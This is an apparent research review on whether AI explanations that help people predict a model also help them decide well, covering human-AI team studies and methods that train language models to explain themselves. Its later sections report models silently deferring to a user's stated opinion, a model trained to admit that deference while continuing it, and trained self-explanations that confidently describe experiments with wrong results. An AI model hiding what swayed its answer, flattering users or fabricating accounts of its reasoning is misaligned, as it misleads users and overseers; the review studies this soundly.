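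### Explanations that helped with neither

When an explanation produces a low simulation gain and little benefit to decisions, the result is consistent with the proxy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, though it first looks like another divergence between the two measures.

The study's model forecast a household's electricity use a week ahead. Two language models turned SHAP values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered a forecast, into short written narratives. The researchers chose a method whose narratives had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility in an earlier study. To find out whether such narratives were also useful, they ran five tests with 2,730 judgements in total. The same two language models made all the judgements. In the comparisons below, they always had the inputs, the SHAP values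 and the forecasting model's general accuracy figures, and sometimes a narrative as well.

| Test | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the model's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the first test, which Lukassen and colleagues call forward simulation, the judges saw the forecast and had to say whether it was off by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more. The answer depends on the household's actual consumption as well as on the model, so the task is closer to judging whether advice is wrong than to predicting what the advice will be, which is the usual meaning of forward simulation. The judges were poor at it. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always choosing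 that answer would have scored 48%.

The second test is a true counterfactual simulation. The researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. A judge who always answered "rise" would have scored 47%. Accuracy was 4.6 points higher with the narrative, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a modest loss to a substantial gain. The SHAP values already showed which way each input had pushed the forecast, so the narrative could add little.

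The last two rows come from a single test of reliance. The researchers corrupted the record of past consumption, making cold weeks look low and warm weeks look high, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The language models that wrote the narratives described the misleading SHAP values as if they made sense, and the judges who read the narratives noticed half as many of the corrupted cases. Average accuracy could hide this. Taking the figures at face value, the narratives would raise overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 18% of forecasts were corrupted, because they slightly helped the judges recognise the reliable ones.

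The narratives also produced no significant gain in accuracy in the remaining two tests. One of these included a placebo, a narrative written for a different week. The judges estimated the model's error about as well with the placebo (45.8%) as with the real narrative (47.9%) or no narrative (45.0%). Both kinds of narrative seemed to make them slightly more confident.

The narratives did not clearly improve simulation or estimates of error, and they made the judges worse at detecting unreliable forecasts. This is evidence that a well-written explanation can be useless or harmful. It is not evidence against simulatability as a proxy, because the narratives did not clearly improve simulation in the first place. The judges were also language models, and people might respond differently. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* showed how easily such judges can bypass an explanation.

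### Different simulation tests can favour different explanations

An explanation may do well on one simulation test and badly on another. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, for instance, prototype explanations significantly helped people predict a model's output on a changed input but not on a new one.

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties behind such differences. Their explanations assigned a weight to each input and varied in sparsity and robustness. Sparse explanations give most inputs a weight of zero, so there is less to read. Robust explanations change little between similar cases. Each explanation was as faithful as possible within these constraints, and a fourth type was faithful but neither sparse nor robust.

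Nofshin and colleagues first ran the tests with simple computer models in place of people, then checked the results on 156 people, who diagnosed imaginary aliens so that prior knowledge couldn't help. They used three tasks:

- In forward simulation, the faithful and the sparse explanations were expected to be best. People did better with the faithful ones than with those that were both sparse and robust, but most other differences were unclear.
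- In counterfactual simulation, the robust explanations were expected to be best. Among all participants, they clearly beat only the sparse ones.
- In the forbidden-feature task, people had to say whether a decision had relied on a trait that it should have ignored. They did best with the faithful explanations, as expected.

Robust explanations can be expected to help with changed inputs because they describe the general trend, which is a better guide than the local slope to what happens after a large change. On a curve that rises overall but has small ripples, for example, a faithful explanation at one point describes the local slope, which may be downhill.

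If forward and counterfactual simulation rank explanations differently, they can't both match the ranking by team accuracy, and an evaluator would have to know which test to use before relying on either. However, the evidence that the rankings differ is thin. Each condition had a median of 10 people, and only 7 of the 17 differences expected from the computer models were confirmed. The count rose to 13 among the better half of participants in each condition, but selecting people by their score is a lenient way to test a prediction about scores. The three tasks also used different underlying rules for the AI, which may partly explain the different rankings.

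None of the three tasks measures team accuracy. The forbidden-feature task comes closest to a real job, since a bank's compliance officer might have to check whether a model used an applicant's gender. But the right answer depends only on the model, so an officer could get it right every time without being able to predict which applicants will repay.

### Evidence for a link

The strongest evidence that simulation scores predict decision accuracy comes from the apartment experiments usually cited against that claim. In both of the first two experiments, the clear eight-feature model was the hardest to simulate, and people who saw it deviated most from the model's good predictions and made the largest price errors. Simulation scores would have correctly identified the worst of the four presentations, but choosing the highest score would have meant picking the clear two-feature model, which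 did no better than the black boxes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing their results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. It's also unclear whether people decided poorly because the model was hard to simulate. Too many numbers on the screen could have made each task harder independently. In that case, simulation would still be useful for detecting an overwhelming display, but it might not detect explanations that are easy to read yet unhelpful.

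Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested four explanation methods, more than most studies: the general importance of each feature, its contribution to the current prediction, similar past cases, and changes that would reverse the prediction. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In the other, 561 people judged what kind of tree dominated an area of forest. Each person made 32 decisions, first alone and then with the model's prediction, and later answered questions that tested their understanding of the model. Wang and Yin also measured whether people trusted the model too much, too little or appropriately.

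A later extension, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three such experiments. On tasks that people knew little about, many of the explanations did not improve understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty, or the calibration of trust. On tasks that people knew more about, showing each feature's contribution achieved more of these aims, even with a complex model. Understanding and appropriate trust may therefore improve together in some conditions. But both may depend on people's knowledge of the subject, in which case a high score for understanding in one field would be weak evidence about decisions in another. The experiments are also indirect evidence on whether simulation scores predict decision accuracy, because questions about how a model works are not quite the same as a simulation test, and well-calibrated trust is not the same as accuracy.

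The link might be stronger when a person has to coordinate with an AI instead of judging its advice, because knowing a partner's next move is directly useful for coordination. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja and Ghuy, 2022) studied people working with a machine whose strategy they did not know beforehand. It examined how explanations affected people's awareness of the situation and how different levels of awareness affected the team's performance. Even in this setting, whether explanations helped depended strongly on who was in the team.

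### How much the evidence can settle

| Study | Explanations compared | Measure of prediction or understanding | Measure of decisions | Result for the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Four presentations of a model | Forward simulation | Deviation and price error | Fails to identify the best, may identify the worst |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Two | Forward simulation | Accuracy with advice | Agrees overall, misses a difference on AI-wrong cases |
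| Van der Waa and colleagues | Two | Understanding of the system's behaviour | Accuracy with advice | Small gain in understanding, none in decisions |
| Casolin and colleagues | Three | Interpretability | Reliance | Apparent gain in interpretability, more reliance on wrong advice |
| Lukassen and colleagues | One, with language models as judges | Counterfactual simulation | Recognising unreliable forecasts | No clear gain in simulation, harm to reliance |
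| Wang and Yin | Four | Questions about the model | Calibration of trust | May improve together where people know the subject |

Only the first two studies in the table clearly tested both whether people could predict a model's outputs and how well they decided with its advice. Together they covered six conditions, two of which were black boxes with no explanations. Adding van der Waa and colleagues' rules and examples makes eight, and accepting looser measures of understanding, as in the studies by Wang and Yin and by Casolin and colleagues, brings the total to 15. Many well-known trials, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, can't be added because their participants never had to predict the AI's outputs.

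Researchers can't simply pool the results, because an error of $100,000 on an apartment and a wrong answer about a meal have no common scale, and each study used a different model. They have to calculate a correlation across explanations that people used for the same task, and none of these studies compared more than four. If the true correlation between simulation scores and team accuracy were 0.5, a researcher would need about 29 explanations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if both scores contained no measurement error. If the correlation were 0.7, they would need about 14.

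Even in a large sample, simulation scores could correlate with decision accuracy without the explanations having any effect, because careful people tend to do well at both tasks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first two experiments contain both scores for well over a thousand people, and the people who simulated the model best may also have priced apartments best simply because they were more careful.

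Existing studies are better suited to testing stronger claims. The apartment experiments are good evidence against the claim that making a model easier to simulate reliably improves decisions, because simulation improved a lot, the result was replicated, and people's decisions had plenty of room to improve. The meal experiments are evidence against the claim that explanations with equal simulation scores are interchangeable. Neither set of experiments rules out the weaker claim that, across many explanations, higher simulation scores tend to go with somewhat better decisions. Until someone tests that claim on a few dozen explanations, evaluators have no measured correlation for estimating how much team accuracy would rise with a given gain in simulation score.

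## Why predicting the AI and deciding well with it come apart

In most decision tasks, people can already see the AI's output, so they need to judge whether it is right, not predict it. In the pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a two-feature model priced one apartment at $1.33 million, which was $331,000 too high, and another at $1.68 million, which was only $20,000 too low. Someone who knows the model's formula can calculate both predictions equally easily but can't tell from the formula which one to distrust.

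### Knowing where the AI errs

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish an AI's decision boundary, which separates cases by what the AI outputs, from its error boundary, which separates them by whether the output is correct. A simulation test measures knowledge of the decision boundary, but a person deciding whether to accept advice needs to know the error boundary. For example, a doctor who knows that a model often misjudges older patients with high blood pressure can be careful with its advice about them, even if she doesn't know how it reaches its predictions.

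They studied how people learn an error boundary with a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to classify each object as defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. If c is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays off on average only when:

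0.04c − 0.16(1 − c) > 0, so c > 80%

Players had no way to learn which objects were defective, so they could score well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first became wary of small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Players' choices generally got closer to the best possible ones with practice, even though they never had to predict what Marvin would recommend.

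Players scored higher when one simple pattern covered all of Marvin's errors than when the errors followed two. They also found errors harder to learn when Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fitted the pattern. When it also made occasional mistakes on other objects, the share of players who chose the best action stayed close to 50%. Real models' errors are probably more like this last version. Each version had only 25 players. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, so typical users might learn more slowly.

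*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling people how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, so that they don't have to discover its errors by trial and error. For example, a bank could tell its officers that the model is wrong for 40% of applicants who have recently changed jobs. That would help officers decide which recommendations to check, but it wouldn't help them much to predict whether the model will approve a given applicant.

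### A worked example

Suppose a model advises on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. The bank is choosing between two kinds of explanation to show its loan officers. Explanation A states the model's rule, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. This rule makes the model easy to predict, and it sounds sensible even when it gives the wrong answer. Explanation B shows the entry in the applicant's bank statement that most influenced the recommendation, so the officer can check whether the model misread it.

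| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Right advice accepted | 95% of 80 = 76 | 92% of 80 = 73.6 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15% of 20 = 3 | 50% of 20 = 10 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 79 | 83.6 |

A simulation test would favour A, but officers who see A make fewer correct decisions than the model would alone, while officers who see B make more.

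These invented numbers illustrate that a better simulation score can go with worse decisions, but they don't measure how often this happens. The result depends on the AI's accuracy. With A, officers accept 3 percentage points more of the right advice but 35 points more of the wrong advice. If those rates stayed the same, A would lead to better decisions once the AI was more than about 92% accurate, because wrong advice would then be rare enough for the gain to outweigh the harm.

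### Simulation tests force people to pay attention

People can complete a decision task by accepting every recommendation without reading the explanations, but a simulation test prevents this by hiding the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this is why their two kinds of meal explanation, ingredient lists and similar meals, had equal simulation scores but led to different decisions when the AI was wrong. In the simulation task, 61% of people said the ingredient lists took more thought. The researchers suspect that people making their own decisions avoided this effort and accepted the AI's advice.

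Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether making people think harder would improve their decisions. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI advised them, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and so gave wrong advice.

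Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
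| Correct, AI-wrong meals | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people avoid some of the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people without an AI. It also did not improve overall accuracy. Going by the figures, accuracy on the meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so the forcing designs seem to have made people more suspicious of good advice too.

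People liked and trusted the AI least in the conditions where they handled its errors best. The benefit varied between people. Among those who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos regard a simulation test as a strong form of cognitive forcing, so they expect it to make explanations look more useful than they are in practice. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't include a simulation test. Their forcing designs made people pause or commit to an answer, which is different from making them study an explanation.

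In the first two apartment experiments, people shown the most predictable model didn't make better estimates. Forced attention can't account for this, because people had to guess the model's prediction for every apartment before giving their own estimate.

### Explanations can persuade people to accept wrong advice

A clear, simple rule can make a model both easier to predict and more convincing. If people then accept more of its advice whether or not it is right, their simulation scores rise without their getting better at spotting errors. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI at 3.56 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.17 for those who saw only its advice.

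The content of an explanation still affects how much people trust a model. The same paper cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which a better understanding of a biased model made people more cautious. They trusted it almost ten times as much when given misleading explanations as when given truthful ones that revealed the bias.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, offer a way to separate persuasion from better judgement. They calculate how accurate a team would be if people couldn't tell right advice from wrong. Let a be the AI's accuracy, as before, and let m be the share of all its advice that people accept. On a yes-or-no question:

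expected accuracy = m·a + (1 − m)(1 − a)

If the AI is right more than half the time, this rises as people accept more advice, but it never exceeds a. Subtracting it from the actual team accuracy gives the contribution of people's ability to tell right advice from wrong:

contribution of judgement = 2a(1 − a)(p − q)

Again, p is the share of right advice that people accept, and q is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Judgement adds 3.2 points to team accuracy with Explanation A and 13.4 with Explanation B.

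In Mishra and colleagues' experiment with used cars, where the AI was 75% accurate, explanations raised team accuracy by 3 points. By the formula, about 2.1 of those points came from accepting more advice and only 0.9 from better judgement.

Explanations don't always increase acceptance of wrong advice, and the book reviews tested by Bansal and colleagues were an exception.

### Checking advice takes effort

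In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If so, overreliance is partly a choice, and explanations that make advice easier to check could reduce it.

Suppose catching a wrong recommendation is worth ten minutes of a loan officer's time, and a check catches half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 minute on average. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth 15 seconds. So the officer may reasonably ignore an explanation that takes two minutes to read, even if it would help her predict the model very well.

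Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, although the researchers had expected it to help with the medium ones. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a path through it, but in a large maze checking is much easier.

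In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand. A highlighted path takes less effort to check than the same path written as a list of turns, although both show which exit the AI chose. People also relied less on wrong advice when they were paid more for correct answers. A simulation test could miss these effects because participants have to work through the explanation however long it takes.

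The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, which few real tasks offer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage may have to reread the passage to check the AI's argument.

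### Overload, averages and accurate AIs

Too much information can make an explanation useless, but overload alone doesn't explain why simulation and decision scores diverge, because it should usually lower both. It seems to have done so with the clear eight-feature apartment model. Players in *Beyond Accuracy* also scored lower when the objects had more visible features, though those features described the objects and were not part of an explanation.

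Overload could still make the two scores diverge if it affected one task more than the other. In a simulation test, a person only has to predict what the model will do. A loan officer also has to read the application and judge whether the applicant will repay, so she may have no time for an explanation that would have helped her in the test.

Average scores can also hide what happens when the AI is wrong. Explanation A's 90% simulation accuracy could mean that officers predicted all 80 of the model's correct recommendations but only 10 of its 20 wrong ones, which is no better than chance on the cases where they most needed to be careful. The same can happen with decision accuracy. In *To Trust or to Think*, overall accuracy was almost the same with and without cognitive forcing, but when the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as likely to be right with cognitive forcing as without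 it.

A balanced simulation test gives more weight to the AI's errors, but it doesn't measure whether people recognise them as errors. If a person and the model both misclassify a sarcastic review, the person may predict the model's answer correctly without noticing that it is wrong.

When the AI is very accurate, team accuracy has little room to improve. An explanation might raise simulation accuracy from 60% to 90%, but people working with a 95% accurate AI can outperform it by at most 5 points. Even a strong link between simulation accuracy and team accuracy would be hard to detect in such a small range.

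People who reject too much advice can't achieve even that small gain. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a team can't beat the AI on yes-or-no questions if the person rejects more than twice as many recommendations as the AI gets wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the person rejects 25% of its recommendations, the person can correct at most the 10% that were wrong and must replace at least 15% that were right with wrong answers.

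The potential gain is smaller still if people and the AI struggle with the same cases. Bansal and colleagues point out that a much less accurate partner can be useful if their errors are independent of the AI's. But if people are also wrong whenever the AI is, they cannot correct it.

### Whether explanations help by letting people check the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2022) argue that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. They compare this to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Checking a proposed path through a large maze is quick, even though finding one may take a long time.

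On this view, the same format can be useful for one task and useless for another. A highlighted passage from a trusted source can settle a factual question. Highlighted words in a book review show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge whether the review is positive.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They identify five in which explanations helped teams do better than either the person or the AI alone. These involved trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of questions that people answered with an interactive language model. In three other tasks, teams did better than either alone with or without explanations.

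This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. First, Fok and Weld classified studies whose results had already been published, and it isn't always obvious whether an explanation allows verification. If researchers decide this only after seeing whether the explanation helped, the theory becomes very hard to disprove. Second, one of the five successes is doubtful. In an earlier paper, Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, listed the trivia study among those where teams had not beaten the AI. They also noted that the study didn't report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used.

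A better test would state in advance which explanations should work. Fok and Weld suggest one in which an AI recommends one of three maze exits as having the shortest route. They predict that showing the shortest route to each exit should help, because people can compare the routes, but that showing only the route to the recommended exit won't help much.

They also acknowledge several limits to verification. A path that crosses a wall proves the AI's explanation wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit. An explanation can be plausible when the answer is wrong, or flawed when the answer is right. A person who spots a flaw in the explanation of a right answer may reject good advice. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem herself.

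Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. An explanation can at most make it easier for a loan officer to check the evidence, such as whether an applicant missed a payment last year. It can't let her check whether he will repay the next loan. Two applicants with identical files might receive the same recommendation, and one might repay while the other defaults.

Detecting an error is also only part of the task when there are many possible answers. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI classifies images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time. Two people can tell perfectly when it is right, and otherwise classify the image themselves. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%:

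first person: 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%

second person: 10% + 90% × 50% = 55%

Both use the AI's advice equally well, but the second person still gets almost half of the images wrong.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If an AI guesses an answer and then finds a source that proves it, citing the source as its explanation misrepresents how the AI reached the answer, but the reader can still use the source to check it.

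### Whether simulatability is at least necessary

Someone who accepts this might still argue that simulatability is a minimum requirement, because an explanation that doesn't help people predict the AI can't help them use its advice.

Cited sources can help people decide well without helping them predict the AI. Suppose an AI says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites an encyclopaedia entry that gives the year as 1923. The reader can correct the mistake, but she still can't predict what the AI will say about the next bridge. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. It seems unlikely that the sources worked by making the AI more predictable, but the trial didn't measure simulatability, so its results don't rule this out. The highlighted maze paths are similar, because a path through one maze doesn't show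 which exit the AI will choose in another.

The encyclopaedia entry lets the reader correct the date whether or not it helps her predict the AI's other answers. It may also help her do that. If the entry says who designed the bridge, for example, she could expect the AI to get that right if asked. Hong and Roth found that showing a simulator the most influential sentence in a passage improved its predictions about other questions on the same passage.

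Knowing the right answer can also falsely raise simulation scores, but a balanced test should largely remove this effect. A better-designed test would therefore give a source less credit for supplying the right answer.

The requirement is easier to defend if it concerns predicting the AI's errors instead of its outputs. To improve people's judgement of advice, an explanation must help them tell when the advice is right. The encyclopaedia entry does that, but a simulation test isn't designed to measure it. Some improvements in team accuracy come from persuasion alone, so even this narrower requirement doesn't apply to all of them.

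### When the two should agree

Being able to predict the AI is directly useful when a person must decide whether to hand over a task before seeing the output. Suppose the bank lets its model decide some applications automatically, and an officer chooses which ones to send to it. Let s be the share of the model's outputs that she predicts correctly, and h the share of applications on which her own judgement is correct. If these two kinds of error are unrelated, then for a yes-or-no decision:

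chance of correctly judging whether the model will be right = s·h + (1 − s)(1 − h)

| Officer's own accuracy (h) | Simulation accuracy 75% | Simulation accuracy 90% | Output already visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| 70% | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An explanation that raises an officer's simulation accuracy from 75% to 90% helps her choose which applications to hand over to the AI if she has good judgement. It helps less if her judgement is weaker, and not at all if she is guessing. Once she can see the AI's output, she no longer has to predict it, so her simulation accuracy no longer matters.

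Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure. It usually works well but can fail in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it when they see snow. They can do this before taking the picture because they know both how the camera tends to behave and how the picture should look.

Simulation and decision scores should also rise together when an explanation reveals a rule that the person can see is wrong for the case. Fok and Weld describe an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this can expect the AI to react to similar marks in future scans, and she knows that they are a poor reason for a diagnosis. The loan officer in the first section used the same kind of knowledge to overrule the model when it refused a surgeon who had just started a new job.

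This depends on the explanation being faithful, since otherwise the doctor may distrust the AI for a reason that didn't affect its answer. It also depends on the bad rule usually producing bad answers. A patient with a mark outside the lung may still have cancer, so the doctor needs to examine the scan herself before rejecting the diagnosis.

The person must also know what the rule is, which a high simulation score doesn't guarantee. Some people in the experiment by Baer and colleagues predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern. If a doctor could predict the AI's diagnoses but didn't realise that they depended on marks outside the lung, the doctor would have no reason to distrust those diagnoses.

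## What training explanations for simulatability achieves

To train a model for simulatability, a developer has it write an explanation, lets a simulator use the explanation to predict the model's output, and rewards the model when the prediction is right. This has worked well for one narrow purpose, revealing that a planted hint swayed a model's answer. It has improved explanations of ordinary behaviour much less, and no trial seems to have tested whether it helps people make better decisions.

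### Early attempts

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) searched for a model that people could simulate quickly. They trained 500 decision trees to predict whether a mushroom was poisonous, and another 500 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After discarding the less accurate trees, they timed machine-learning researchers as they worked out a tree's answers from a diagram. An algorithm used these times to choose which tree to test next, and over ten rounds it found trees that people could simulate faster. The chosen tree for mushrooms had few nodes and short paths, while the one for incomes used few features. This suggests that no single definition of simplicity suits every task.

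Lage and colleagues treated simulation as a stand-in when the real task is undefined. They noted that a developer could use error detection or joint decision-making instead.

Hase and colleagues trained the explanations themselves. In the study that introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability, a model learned to write explanations while a simulator learned to predict the model from them. The model's reward was:

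reward = α · P(output | input, explanation) − (1 − α) · P(output | explanation)

P is the probability the simulator assigns to the model's actual output, and α sets the balance between the two terms. An explanation scores higher if it helps a simulator that also has the input, and lower if it reveals the output by itself.

The results were modest. On common-sense questions, the share of one model's explanations that leaked the answer fell from 86% to 75%. But under the more stable training method, only one of the four changes in leakage-adjusted score was statistically significant. That score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, which means the explanations still misled the simulator on balance. The other method, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, gave unstable results.

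In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) trained an explainer to help a "student" model imitate a "teacher" model. The explainer marked which parts of a text or image had mattered to the teacher, and the student learned with the help of those marks. The researchers then adjusted the explainer according to how well the student predicted the teacher on examples without explanations. Students predicted the teacher significantly better after learning from these explanations than from those produced by standard methods. The researchers never changed the teacher, so the improvement couldn't have come from a simpler model.

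### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts apply the same idea to the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, has five steps:

1. The researchers pair each question with a changed version. In the cue-based form, the original question contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the changed question leaves it out. In the general form, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking which organisms appear last after a forest fire instead of first.
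2. The model answers both questions, reasoning step by step.
3. A simulator sees the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. It also makes this prediction after seeing the original answer without the reasoning. Comparing the two predictions shows what the reasoning added.
4. If the simulator predicted wrongly from the reasoning, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right. For cues, the rewritten version openly says that the cue influenced the answer.
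5. The model trains on the helpful reasoning as something to imitate and on the unhelpful reasoning as something to avoid.

The model then repeats steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. For the general form, the researchers keep only the changed questions on which the model and the simulator would give different answers. This stops the simulator from succeeding by answering the question itself.

Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

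loss = −w · log p(e⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · w · log(1 − p(e⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here p(e, y | x) is the probability that the model responds to question x with reasoning e and answer y. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the helpful example (marked +) and less likely to produce the unhelpful one (marked −). The weight w is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction, for better or worse, and lower when it did not.

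In one test question, the model had to say whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to have eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving. The cue was a remark that the user thought the answer was no. The model answered "no" both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning didn't mention the user's opinion. Afterwards, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then said it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. From this, the simulator could tell that the model would have answered "yes" without the cue.

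So the model learned to disclose that it was deferring to the user, but it kept deferring. Hase and Potts intended this, since they take no position on which evidence a model should rely on.

### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

To measure how well a simulator could detect a cue's influence from the reasoning, Hase and Potts used:

detection score = √(share of swayed answers detected × share of unswayed answers correctly cleared)

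A simulator that always assumes the cue made no difference scores zero, even when cues rarely sway the model. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised the score by about 35 points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets. When the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, the simulator detected 87% of swayed answers after training, up from 12%, and its false alarm rate stayed below 3%.

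Asking for better reasoning worked less well than training. Describing the simulation test in the prompt for another model, Qwen3-235B, raised the score by 11 points, compared with 36 from training. The benefits of training also carried over to new cues and new sets of questions.

The gains from training did not carry over to cues against an answer, such as a comment in the question marking one option as incorrect. Even after training on such cues, Qwen3-235B improved only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. The model had learned its training examples perfectly but failed to generalise from them. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier evidence that language models handle negation poorly, but they did not establish the cause.

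Training on general changed questions had much smaller effects. On the sentence pairs, simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points, and the simulation gain from seeing the reasoning rather than only the answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. On questions about justice, this gain grew from 1.5 to 3.0 points. On everyday moral questions and legal questions, the simulator improved even when it couldn't see the reasoning, so training had made the model's answers more predictable without making its explanations more informative. On MMLU, simulator accuracy fell slightly.

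Training on cues did not help with general questions, or the other way round.

### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

Planted cues are convenient because the researcher knows what might have swayed the model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviour whose causes nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an investigating model pick out unexpected responses. For each one, the investigator edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

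In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a line of code that generated random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A good explanation of the mistake would let a reader predict this difference.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on thousands of these investigations. Each model learned to answer questions about why it had behaved a certain way with a report like the investigator's, listing causes and the experiments that supported them. The researchers then had five simulators of varying ability predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour, both with the explanations and from the conversation alone.

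Explanations written before training did not help any of the simulators. Mayne and colleagues did find gains, perhaps because most of their tests used tables of facts about people instead of odd behaviour in long conversations. Explanations written after training helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident descriptions of specific experiments, often with the wrong results.

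A test with planted hints gives some evidence of what the models had learned. The table shows how often their explanations attributed the answer to the hint, before and after training.

| Model and type of hint | Hint made little difference | Hint changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% → 82% | 1% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 1% → 58% | 9% → 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 31% | 0% → 61% |
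| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 3% → 29% | 38% → 70% |

The smaller model learned to attribute its answers to hints about equally often whether or not the hints had changed them. Training would therefore look like a great success if we examined only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The larger model learned to distinguish those cases from the others to some extent.

Both models did better when they trained on a simpler task, answering yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They became roughly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations and is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. But when the researchers trained two small models to predict each other, each predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. So this skill may come from learning patterns in a model's behaviour, without any special insight the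 model has into its own workings.

### Why the results differ

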